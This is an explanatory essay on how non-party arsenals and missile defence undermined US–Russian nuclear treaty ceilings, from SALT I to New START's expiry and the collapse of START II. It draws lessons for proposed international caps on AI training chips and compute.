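# How Outside Arsenals and Missile Defence Undermined Nuclear Ceilings, and What That Means for Caps on AI Chips

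## What does a treaty ceiling on weapons limit, and what does it leave out?

Nuclear arms control treaties limit the nuclear weapons that states may build, keep or deploy. The United States negotiated a series of them with the Soviet Union and later Russia, beginning with the 1972 accords from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The series ended on 5 February 2026, when the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) expired without a successor. Isachenkov (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, that this left the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century.

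American and Russian officials disagree about why the limits ended. The Americans point to China, which never joined any of these treaties, while the Russians point to American missile defences, which no treaty has capped since 2002. Each government also accuses the other of breaking its commitments. The dispute is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers want an international agreement to limit the specialised chips used to train it, and any such agreement would also have countries outside it and things it did not cover.

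Governments have wanted these treaties for more than their numerical limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022) lists other benefits, including early warning of cheating, easier military planning and some assurance that if one side cuts its weapons, the other will too. It also observes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned forces much. *Four options for arms control after New START* (2026), by the arms control analyst Amy Woolf, counts monitoring and predictability among that year's losses, alongside the limits themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics answer that without strict enforcement, the United States ends up keeping its promises while others break theirs.

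### What a ceiling counts

An arsenal ceiling is a treaty limit on how many weapons of a named kind a state may hold. A ban on a whole class of weapon is a ceiling of zero. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

Most of the other treaties dealt with strategic weapons, which can reach the other side's homeland from far away. The vehicles that carry them are heavy bombers, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are based in underground silos or on mobile launchers. New START, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

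New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads covered those counted for ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, and left out warheads in storage. For a missile, inspectors counted the warheads mounted on it. A bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. Under START II, an earlier treaty that never took effect, a bomber would have counted as the number of warheads it could carry, so one with room for twelve would have counted as twelve. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the 1,550 limit 74 per cent below the 6,000 of the first START treaty, but the two treaties counted warheads differently, so the percentage does not measure the change in the number of actual weapons.

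New START did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, the US Defense Department estimates that Russia has roughly 1,900 of them, compared with about 200 American bombs.

What a treaty ceiling limits depends on the unit it counts. The 1972 Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I that dealt with offensive weapons, froze missile launchers but did not limit bombers or warheads. It also left out mobile ICBMs because the Soviet Union refused to include them; the United States could only declare that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) gives the United States 1,054 ICBM launchers and a ceiling of 710 submarine tubes, which add up to 1,764. But the United States started with 656 tubes and could add the other 54 only by retiring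 54 older ICBM launchers, so its real maximum was 1,710.

### Who is bound

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and any other state is a non-party. For New START, the non-parties included every nuclear power except the United States and Russia. The treaty forbade its two parties to transfer strategic weapons to anyone else, which closed off one way around the ceiling, but it did not limit what a third country built for itself.

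The parties to a treaty can also change after it is signed. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, strategic weapons that had belonged to one party were left in four states. START I, signed that July, came into force only in December 1994, after Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to give up the weapons and become parties.

The table lists the seven agreements most relevant here. SORT is the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, also called the Moscow Treaty, and the ABM Treaty is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The limits and dates come mainly from the Arms Control Association.

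| Treaty | Parties | What it limited | Number for each side | Signed | Entered into force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | US, USSR | ICBM and submarine missile launchers | US: 1,054 ICBM launchers, up to 710 submarine tubes. USSR: 1,618 and up to 950. Extra tubes only in exchange for older launchers | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | Expired 3 Oct 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | US, USSR, later successor states | Defences against strategic missiles | 100 interceptors at each of two sites; one site only under a 1974 protocol | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | US withdrew 13 June 2002 |
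| INF Treaty | US, USSR, later successor states | Ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Zero | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | US withdrew 2 Aug 2019 |
| START I | US, USSR, later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Strategic delivery vehicles and warheads | 1,600 vehicles, 6,000 warheads | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | Expired 5 Dec 2009 |
| START II | US, Russia | Deployed strategic warheads; multiple-warhead ICBMs | 3,000–3,500 warheads; zero multiple-warhead ICBMs | 3 Jan 1993 | **Never entered into force** | Russia renounced it 14 June 2002 |
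| SORT | US, Russia | Deployed strategic warheads | 1,700–2,200 | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | New START replaced it 5 Feb 2011 |
| New START | US, Russia | Deployed strategic warheads, delivery vehicles, launchers | 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed vehicles, 800 launchers and bombers | 8 April 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | Expired 5 Feb 2026 |

The limits in two of these entries, START II and SORT, never applied. START II never became legally binding, although both the US Senate and the Russian parliament voted to approve it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START II* records that Russia renounced it one day after the ABM Treaty ended. SORT did come into force, but its warhead limit was due to apply only on 31 December 2012, the same day the treaty was to lapse, and New START replaced it almost two years before that.

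Restraint can also outlast an agreement's end date. Global Zero's *From SALT to START* notes that after the Interim Agreement expired, both governments said they would keep honouring it while they negotiated a second SALT treaty.

### How a state leaves

Some ceilings expire on a set date. New START was to last ten years and could be extended by up to five, and the two governments agreed to the full five in 2021. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, so a party that wanted to end its obligations had to withdraw.

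Arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal through a supreme-interests clause. The ABM Treaty let a party withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*). The party had to give the other side six months' notice and state what those events were. New START had nearly the same wording but required three months' notice. No court or panel reviews the decision, so the clause requires little more of a government than giving a reason and waiting. President George W. Bush gave notice under the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the United States' withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*).

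The extraordinary events that justify leaving a treaty can involve weapons or countries that the treaty does not cover. In May 1972, before the ABM Treaty was signed, the American delegation told the Soviet delegation that a failure to agree fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardise US supreme interests and would be grounds for withdrawal. A draft of Russia's START II ratification law, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative dates to December 1998, named a nuclear build-up by states outside the treaty as one such event.

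A milder response than withdrawal is an escalator clause, which lets parties exceed a limit, by a stated procedure, when another state's arms buildup threatens them. The Interim Agreement had no such clause. The Soviet Union tried to add one by declaring that if America's NATO allies increased their number of modern missile submarines, it would have the right to build correspondingly more of its own. The United States replied that it did not accept this claim.

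### Second strikes, MIRVs and missile defence

Much of the argument over ceilings is about the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons a state could still use after a first attack. If that force is large enough and can reach its targets, an enemy gains nothing by striking first. A government judging whether a ceiling is safe therefore considers how many of its weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets, not just how many it has.

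A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) is a missile carrying several warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. Russia's RT-23 ICBM carried ten. One such missile can threaten ten enemy silos, but a single incoming warhead can destroy it in its own silo, so its owner has a reason to fire early in a crisis. Good Authority's *Good to Know* describes this pressure as "use or lose", and START II was meant to ease it by banning land-based MIRVs. MIRVs also undermined SALT I, which did not restrict them even though the United States had tested them before the talks opened, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* recounts that the number of warheads kept growing while the number of launchers did not change.

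Missile defences are systems meant to destroy incoming missiles or warheads before they reach their targets. The ABM Treaty listed their parts as interceptor missiles, launchers and the radars that guide the interceptors. It allowed a few sites but prohibited a defence of the whole national territory, which left each side confident that its retaliatory missiles would get through. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the reasoning was that a state facing a missile defence has an incentive to build more offensive weapons to overwhelm it.

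### Weapons of outsiders and capabilities outside the count

China's nuclear arsenal is the clearest example of weapons left outside a ceiling because their owner never joined the treaty. When New START expired, the American delegate at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva said that it had covered "exactly zero Chinese nuclear weapons" and that China was on course for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The projection is Washington's, and the delegate was arguing for letting the treaty lapse, but New START indisputably did not limit China's weapons. Russia has similar concerns about other countries outside the treaty, chiefly Britain and France.

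Missile defence is an example of a linked capability, meaning something the ceiling does not limit but that changes the value of the weapons it does limit. The preamble to New START acknowledged a relationship between offensive and defensive arms that would become more important as offensive numbers fell. But the treaty's articles set no limit on how many interceptors either side could have. They only forbade the parties to put interceptors in launchers built for ICBMs or submarine missiles, or to put those missiles in interceptor launchers, with an exception for silos already converted.

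New START counted ICBMs, but it left out China's because China never signed. It did not count missile interceptors at all, even those of the United States, which did sign. The parties could limit interceptors between themselves, if they were willing, by adding them to the weapons the treaty counts. To deal with Chinese missiles, they would have to bring China into the treaty or leave themselves room to respond. Either omission can lead a government to conclude that a ceiling it once accepted has become too low.

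### AI chips

Proposals to limit AI hardware raise the same questions of what to count and whom to bind. Compute refers both to the operations used to train an AI model and to the capacity to perform them. Since chips differ in power, analysts express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. A chip stock cap would limit the AI computing hardware a state or firm may hold. A per-run training cap would limit the compute used to train any single model, however many chips the developer owned. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty with a per-run cap of 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, which limits where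 chips may be rather than how many a country may have. They expect models trained at the cap to become more capable over time, partly through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. No international chip cap of any kind exists. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported a further understanding in November about military decisions. The American export restrictions described in Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) are unilateral. A bargain between the two governments to pace AI development remains a proposal,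 and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will refuse any version that leaves it permanently in second place.

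## How can a missile defence or a third country's weapons make a ceiling too low?

A missile defence can make a ceiling too low by reducing how many warheads would get through in retaliation. A third country's arsenal can do so by adding to the forces that a state thinks it must match or be able to destroy. Simple algebra shows how both work. The figures in the worked examples are illustrative, not estimates of any country's real losses or needs.

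### Interceptors and surviving warheads

Suppose a state has N warheads and a fraction s of them survives a first strike. The attacker's missile defence then intercepts D of the warheads fired back. The number that arrive is:

sN − D

Suppose a state has 1,550 warheads (N), the New START limit, of which 15% would survive a first strike (s = 0.15), and its adversary's defence can stop 100 (D = 100). About 232 warheads survive and 132 get through. For 232 to get through despite the defence, about 332 must survive, which takes an arsenal of about 2,217, or 667 more than the limit. Each warhead the defence stops raises the requirement by 1/s, or nearly seven warheads, because the first strike would destroy most of the added warheads too.

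The same defence does more damage to a smaller arsenal:

| Warheads before the attack | Survivors at 15% | Arriving after 100 interceptions | Share of the retaliation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 900 | 800 | 11% |
| 1,550 | 232 | 132 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 50 | 67% |
| 600 | 90 | 0 | 100% |

A state that could ignore a missile defence under START I's limit of 6,000 warheads might worry a great deal about the same defence under New START's limit of 1,550, as the parties recognised in New START's preamble.

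The result also depends heavily on the surviving fraction, s. If a more accurate first strike halved s to 0.075, only 116 warheads would survive and 16 would arrive. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in *Optimal Deterrence* (2025) that China and Russia mainly fear this combination, in which American strikes would destroy most of their missiles and defences would "mop up" the rest.

A state can respond by raising s, the share of its warheads that survives, instead of N, the number it has. If 21.5 per cent survived instead of 15, an arsenal of 1,550 would again get 232 through. The state could raise s without breaking a limit on numbers by keeping more submarines at sea or moving missiles between shelters. Preparing to launch missiles before the incoming warheads land also raises s, but it increases the risk that a false alarm starts a war. If the state did add warheads, it would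 need fewer if it put them where more would survive. Offsetting 100 interceptions would take about 167 extra warheads on submarines with a 60 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 667 at 15 per cent.

D is the number of warheads stopped, not the number of interceptors built. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, note that the United States has historically needed several interceptors to destroy one warhead reliably. They conclude that an adversary can add warheads far more cheaply than the United States can add interceptors. That conclusion is weaker for a state whose forces are vulnerable. If each interception takes four interceptors and only 15 per cent of warheads survive, four interceptors offset nearly seven new warheads. Adding warheads is then cheaper only if each one costs less than about three-fifths as much as an interceptor.

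### Why planners count defences that do not exist yet

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against strategic missiles. If it used four against each warhead, it could stop 11. To offset that at a survival rate of 15 per cent, an opponent would need about 73 extra warheads, less than 5 per cent of New START's limit. *What comes after New START?* (2026), from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), judges that Russian and Chinese missiles could easily overwhelm the current system. It adds that both governments worry more about the defences the United States might build later.

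They have reason to look that far ahead, because nuclear forces take a long time to build and then stay in service for decades. Acton expects the last of America's new missile submarines in about 2040 and the last of its new ICBMs perhaps in 2050, with both serving for forty years or more. A planner choosing the size of such a force needs a value of D for the 2050s. A government that accepts a treaty limit for ten or fifteen years has the same problem over a shorter period, because it has to guess what the other side will deploy in that time.

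Underestimating a defence is also more dangerous than overestimating it. A state that overestimates it wastes money on warheads, while a state that underestimates it may lose its ability to retaliate. In the first example, no warheads would get through a defence able to stop 232. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, held that American "security depends on assuming a worst possible case". A Russian or Chinese planner who thinks the same way will use a high estimate of D, and could order more warheads even if the defence never works. Acton and Panda therefore expect ambitious American defence plans, most recently President Trump's Golden Dome, to prompt build-ups in Beijing and Moscow well before the defences could do much against either arsenal.

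### Three arsenals and parity

Parity means having as many weapons as a rival. Two states can both have it, and equal limits suited most of the American treaties with Moscow for that reason. Now suppose that there are three states, with arsenals A, B and C, and that each wants at least as many weapons as the other two combined:

A ≥ B + C

B ≥ A + C

C ≥ A + B

Adding the three lines gives A + B + C ≥ 2(A + B + C). No positive number is at least twice itself, and an arsenal cannot be negative, so all three must be zero. Even if just A and B have this aim, they can both succeed only if C has no weapons, because adding the top two lines gives 0 ≥ 2C.

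The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich makes the same argument with numbers in the Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*. If China, Russia and the United States each deployed 1,550 weapons, American strategists might want another 1,550 to match the other two combined. Russian strategists would probably want the same, and China would not willingly give up its new parity, so all three would keep building without reaching their goals.

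Less ambitious aims can also start a race. Suppose that Russia wants only to equal the United States, while the United States wants to equal Russia and have 600 more warheads to target China. Six hundred is a plausible figure for an illustration because Acton and Panda say that planners generally assign two warheads to each ICBM silo, and Kingston Reif, a senior Pentagon arms control official until 2024, puts China's recent construction at more than 300 silo-based ICBMs in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* (2026).

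Both sides start at 1,550 warheads. The United States goes to 2,150 and Russia matches it. The United States then needs 2,750, and Russia matches that too. After three rounds each has 3,350, although China has added nothing. No pair of numbers would satisfy both governments, because the United States wants a lead of 600 and Russia will not accept any lead.

Acton and Panda expect a real race to go much like this, but slowly and unevenly, because governments buy weapons in large batches years apart. The United States would probably begin by "uploading", which means moving stored warheads onto missiles that have room for more. Russia would respond in kind to protect its ability to retaliate and, for political reasons, to remain Washington's equal. China would continue its build-up, and American planners would then have more targets to cover. In *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle*,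 an article in a Russian foreign policy journal, Luchina (2025) also thinks a three-way race has begun, and considers it fundamentally different from the Cold War race and possibly very hard to stop.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The climb of 600 a round depends on Russia matching every American increase in full. If Russia matched only half of what the United States added above 1,550, the race would stop at 2,750 American warheads and 2,150 Russian ones. Both totals would exceed the old ceiling, but a new treaty could hold them at those levels.

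The argument about three arsenals also assumes that every weapon counts against both rivals. An American ICBM does, because it can reach either Russia or China. In *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World* (2026), Lowther and Cimbala, who want a much larger American force, suggest deploying some weapons where their range would let them strike only one of the two countries. In principle this avoids the contradiction, since the United States could equal Russia with one set of weapons and China with another. But the idea works best for short-range weapons based near the target, so it is little help in setting a ceiling on intercontinental forces.

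Whether a ceiling holds depends more on what governments want their weapons to do than on how many rivals they have. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces "counterforce", and their aim is usually to limit the damage the enemy can do. Counterforce aims can break a ceiling even when there are only two states. Suppose two states have A and B warheads, all on single-warhead missiles in silos, and each wants two warheads for every silo on the other side. Then A must be at least 2B and B at least 2A, which is again possible only if both are zero.

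A state that is content with assured retaliation has a much easier problem. If it wants R warheads to survive for use against each of two rivals, it needs sN to be at least 2R, plus D if the rivals have missile defences. The size of the rivals' arsenals matters only if it affects s. More enemy warheads put more silos at risk, but they do not help an enemy find a submarine at sea.

Krepinevich also applies this test, using McNamara's 1964 estimate that 400 surviving weapons could destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. If 400 of 1,550 American warheads would survive a Russian attack, then keeping 400 for each of two rivals, or 800 in total, would arguably take an arsenal of 3,100. That is double New START's limit, but it is a one-time increase. The result also depends heavily on how many surviving warheads are needed to deter each rival. If 100 were enough,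 the same survival rate would require an arsenal of only 775.

Krepinevich calls the calculation merely illustrative. He acknowledges that submarines on patrol might provide the reserve, though they eventually have to return to port. He also acknowledges that three countries with such different populations would need different numbers.

History suggests that governments can accept large inequalities in arsenals. According to Acton and Panda, only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States and Russia, have pursued counterforce capabilities. For decades China kept a few hundred weapons at most, while each superpower's stockpile exceeded 20,000 at its Cold War height. China is now expanding its arsenal quickly, so its past restraint may not last. A formal ceiling can also be harder to accept than unilateral restraint. As Acton points out, China's choice to have fewer weapons was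 quite different from signing a treaty that would make its inferiority official.

### How many weapons do two nuclear rivals require?

American strategists disagree about whether the United States can deter Russia and a much stronger China with the force New START allowed. The most influential official case for doing more came from the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States in October 2023. *A Not-So-Strategic Posture Commission* (Mount 2023) describes its twelve members as former government officials. Each party appointed six of them, and all twelve signed the report.

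The commission said the United States was about to face two nuclear peers and was unprepared. It found the existing modernisation programme inadequate and recommended urgent preparations to upload stored warheads once New START ended, and planning for a larger force in the longer term. It did not say how many weapons the country needed or endorse matching both rivals' combined arsenals.

Krepinevich also thinks the pressure to use weapons or lose them, which two nuclear states already face in a crisis, would outweigh any caution that a third state adds. An attacker might hesitate because using up weapons on one rival would leave it more exposed to the other. But if American leaders believed a Chinese strike was coming, they would worry about losing weapons to China and then having to face Russia with whatever was left. He also thinks low ceilings may tempt other countries to catch up, since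 India or Pakistan could hope to reach 1,550 weapons but hardly 6,000, so he considers whether much higher limits for the three largest powers would be safer.

Supporters of a larger American force now argue that Russia and China might act together, or that one might take advantage of an American war with the other. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, pointed to Russian uranium shipments to China and Russian help for North Korea's missile programme. Lyons (2026) argued in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* that planners should no longer judge the force by whether it can deter one major adversary. Robert Kadlec, a Pentagon official, told Congress in 2026 that the American force must deter Russia and China at once, even during a major conventional war with one of them, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base. But he did not think the United States needed as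 many weapons as the two combined.

Most advocates of expansion agree with Kadlec on that point. Amato (2026), in *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START*, proposes about 2,400 deployed warheads, about 55 per cent above the treaty limit. Around 1,440 would be on submarines, 900 on ICBMs and 60 on bombers, by New START's counting rule. This force could attack the nuclear forces of either Russia or China while keeping a credible deterrent against the other. Amato also argues that totals on paper overstate what a president could use, because conventional fighting would destroy some bombers, submarines must return to port, and missiles carrying more warheads may lose range.

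*Three Truths About the End of New START and What It Means*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in February 2026, likewise favours a more varied and somewhat larger arsenal but rejects a massive build-up. Lowther and Cimbala go furthest. They want American forces to equal those of China, Russia and North Korea together, rising and falling as those countries' forces do. They accept that this could cause an arms race, which they consider far less harmful than inferiority.

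Critics reply that the existing US arsenal is large enough to deter both China and Russia. Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) argued this in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, published the month the commission reported. The Arms Control Association's *Does the United States Need More Nuclear Weapons?* (2024) called expanding Russian and American deployed forces unnecessary, counterproductive and expensive.

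In a more detailed 2025 study, Acton argues that American forces, if kept modern, could inflict unacceptable damage on any combination of adversaries after any plausible attack. The demand for more weapons comes from counterforce targeting, which means aiming at enemy nuclear weapons, the most numerous targets on the American list. Acton proposes aiming only at conventional forces and the industries that support a war.

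Acton also doubts that counterforce would protect the United States even with more warheads. Mobile missiles can be hidden under bridges and in tunnels. Russia can launch its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads land, and the Pentagon believes that China is close to being able to do so. Both countries can also build more weapons. A study group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that supports counterforce conceded that the policy would probably not spare the United States death and destruction on an unacceptable scale, but argued that saving some lives would still have moral value. Acton responds that threatening an enemy's nuclear forces makes nuclear war more likely, so the policy puts lives at risk overall.

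Reif thinks whether the United States needs more deployed warheads depends on how large China's arsenal becomes. An analysis during President Obama's second term found that the United States could meet its main targeting aims with about a third fewer deployed weapons than New START allowed. A third of the 1,550 limit is about 517 warheads, enough to cover most of the 600 in the illustration above. Amato objects that limits designed for 2010 no longer fit a world with several nuclear adversaries. Reif agrees that there is nothing special about 1,550 and that the United States might need more if China reached or passed the high end of current projections. If China levelled off at about 1,000 warheads, he thinks the case for holding steady would be stronger. He adds that the United States could upload warheads during a crisis instead of deploying them in peacetime, although there might not be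 enough time.

Both camps recognise that rivals may respond to an American increase. An Atlantic Council paper from 2023 estimated that, under existing planning methods, China's growth would probably push the United States to upload one to two thousand warheads, and that China and Russia would then feel pressure to add more. The United States is also poorly placed for a long arms race once it has used up its stored warheads. Acton and Panda report that the government wants to make 80 plutonium warhead cores a year, but that Los Alamos, where it now makes them, has recently produced fewer than ten a year.

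Acton and Panda do not choose between the two schools, because the world has had no nuclear war since 1945 and few crises that came close to one. But the choice determines what sort of treaty is possible. Acton argues that as long as the United States wants to be able to destroy Russian and Chinese nuclear forces at the same time, it cannot accept a limit equal to each of theirs, and neither Russia nor China can accept a limit lower than the American one.

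## Did the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty kill START II?

The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty mostly confirmed that START II had failed. Russia renounced START II on 14 June 2002, one day after the withdrawal freed the United States to build missile defences that might stop the weapons START II limited. But by then START II had been waiting to take effect for more than nine years and had almost no chance of doing so. The dispute over missile defence had done much to block it.

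### The bargain of 1972

The US and Soviet governments linked offensive and defensive limits from the start. They signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on the same day. In the ABM Treaty's preamble, reproduced by the European history archive CVCE, they wrote that they expected limits on defences to improve the conditions for further talks on offensive weapons. The State Department presented the Interim Agreement as a stopgap until those talks produced a fuller treaty.

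The early threat to leave the ABM Treaty came from the United States. In May 1972 its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, warned that it might withdraw if five years passed without a fuller agreement on offensive arms. According to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, Smith wanted the next round of talks to reduce threats to the survival of each side's retaliatory forces. A country has more reason to defend its missiles as they become easier to destroy. The five years ended in 1977 with no such agreement, yet the United States stayed in the treaty for another quarter of a century, so a government may name a ground for withdrawal and not use it.

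By the 1980s the two sides had swapped positions on missile defence, as Yuri Nazarkin, a Soviet negotiator on START I, recalls in the PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024). The Reagan administration wanted to pursue the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences that included lasers and other weapons in space. It adopted a "broad interpretation" of the ABM Treaty that would allow testing there, while Moscow insisted on confining the work to laboratories. In the 1990s it was Russia that threatened to give up limits on offensive weapons if the United States escaped the limits on defences.

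### Why START II was a hard bargain for Russia

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. The treaty would have limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads, with no more than 1,750 on submarines. Washington especially valued its ban on land-based MIRVs. Boese (2002) notes in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* that Bush had called MIRVs "the most destabilizing strategic weapons".

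The ban applied equally to both countries but would have required Russia to give up far more. A party could comply by "downloading" a missile, which meant removing all but one warhead, but in most cases it could remove no more than four. America's Minuteman III carried three warheads, so removing two was enough. Most of Russia's MIRVed ICBMs carried ten and would still have had six, so Russia would have had to scrap them. One exception let it remove five warheads from each of 105 six-warhead SS-19s. It would have had to destroy all its heavy SS-18s, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that it could have reused 90 of their 154 silos for single-warhead missiles. Both countries could keep MIRVs on submarines, which carried most of the American force.

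Lev Rokhlin, chair of the defence committee in the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, calculated that Russia would need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles to reach the treaty's limit. He put the cost at $40–50 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma*. Rokhlin opposed the treaty, so his estimate may be high, but the treaty's supporters also accepted that Russia could not afford to build up to the limit. Without new missiles, Russia's force could fall to about 1,500 warheads. Critics also complained that the United States could store around 2,000 of the warheads it removed and put them back if the treaty collapsed.

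The case for ratifying START II was that Russia's arsenal would shrink anyway, because its missiles were ageing and the factory that had built the SS-18s was in Ukraine. Without the treaty, the United States could stay near START I's limit of 6,000 warheads while Russia fell far behind. Ratification would bring American numbers down as well, and Russia could then press for a START III treaty with a ceiling low enough for it to afford.

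Missile defence strengthened the objections to the MIRV ban. Putting several warheads on one missile is a cheap way to get more warheads past a defence, and this mattered more as Russia's arsenal shrank. Yuriy Maslyukov, a Communist politician, warned in 1998 that Russia might have as few as 300 warheads by 2010, and that even a limited American defence would then put its ability to retaliate in serious doubt. Other Russians expected 1,000 to 1,500 warheads, far more than Maslyukov did, but the worry did not depend on his low figure.

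### Seven years to a Russian vote

The US Senate also delayed its vote on START II, first to wait for START I to enter into force and then because of a dispute over reorganising the State Department. It approved the treaty by 87 votes to 4 on 26 January 1996. Yeltsin had sent the treaty to the Duma in June 1995, but it lacked the support to pass there.

President Bill Clinton and Yeltsin tried to rescue the treaty at a summit in Helsinki in March 1997. They outlined a START III with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, to be negotiated once START II was in force. On 26 September their foreign ministers signed a package of agreements in New York, including a protocol that moved START II's deadline for completing the cuts from 1 January 2003 to 31 December 2007. Many of the Russian missiles would have reached the end of their service lives by then, so Russia would save the expense of destroying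 them early.

The rest of the package concerned the ABM Treaty. A memorandum made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Two "demarcation" statements separated the strategic defences it limited from theatre defences, which protect against shorter-range missiles. According to *Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf, 2003), the treaty would not cover a theatre system with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres a second, provided its owner tested it only against targets with speeds of up to 5 kilometres a second and ranges of less than 3,500 kilometres. Similar limits on test targets applied to systems with faster interceptors, but each government would decide for itself whether such a system complied with the treaty.

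Because the protocol amended START II, the Senate had to vote again, on a text that now came with agreements about missile defence. Clinton decided not to submit any of the package until the Duma had acted.

The Duma repeatedly delayed ratifying START II. In the spring of 1998 Yeltsin forced it to accept his choice of prime minister, and many deputies retaliated by ignoring his other priorities. That June, fewer than 50 deputies came to a meeting about the treaty with the defence and foreign ministers. In December the Communists held up the debate because there was no draft law to finance the nuclear forces. Then American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and the Duma postponed its vote. It set a new date of 2 April 1999, but postponed the vote again after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March.

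Missile defence was only one of the grievances behind these delays. Woolf and Goldman (2001) explain in *Arms Control after START II* that many deputies thought they could use the treaty as leverage over NATO's enlargement, Iraq and Yugoslavia because Washington was so eager for it. But the delay allowed the missile defence dispute to grow. In January 1999 the Clinton administration added $6.6 billion to its defence plans for a national missile defence and announced that it would seek changes to the ABM Treaty.

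At the end of that year, parties allied with Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, gained control of the Duma, and Yeltsin resigned in Putin's favour. The Duma approved START II on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, and the upper house followed five days later by 122 to 15, as Bleek (2000) reported in *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved*. Concern about missile defence was by then helping the treaty in Moscow, because many politicians who still disliked START II had come to see it as something they could offer the Americans in return for keeping the ABM Treaty.

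### The conditions in Russia's ratification law

Putin signed the law ratifying START II on 4 May 2000. The Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* gives a full translation. Two of the law's articles tied the treaty to missile defence in different ways.

Article 2 listed six kinds of extraordinary event that would give Russia the right to withdraw from START II:

- an American breach of START II that endangered Russia's security
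- American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, or a violation of it
- a build-up of strategic weapons by states outside START II that threatened Russia's security
- threatening military decisions by the United States, NATO or any other state, including the deployment of nuclear weapons in countries that joined NATO after January 1993
- the deployment of weapons that interfered with Russia's early-warning system
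- economic or technical events that made it impossible for Russia to carry out the treaty, or that endangered its environment

None of these events would have ended the treaty automatically. Under Article 3, the president had to take diplomatic and other steps to remove the threat and consult parliament before deciding what to do about the treaty.

START II could enter into force only when the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification, the formal documents confirming that each had approved it. Article 9 allowed Russia to make the exchange only after the United States had finished ratifying START II together with the 1997 protocol, the succession memorandum, the two demarcation statements and an agreement on confidence-building measures. In practice, this required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

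The withdrawal right in Article 2 could apply only once START II was in force, so Russia never had occasion to use it. Article 9 had blocked the treaty since May 2000, nineteen months before the United States announced it would leave the ABM Treaty.

### Why the Senate never voted on the 1997 agreements

Clinton never submitted the 1997 agreements because the Senate would probably have rejected them. Thirty-four senators could block approval, and many Republicans thought the ABM Treaty prevented the United States from building defences it needed. Some also argued that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union broke up. If so, approving the succession memorandum would revive the treaty, while rejecting it would leave the United States free to build those defences. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, promised that any amended ABM Treaty from the Clinton administration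 would be "dead on arrival".

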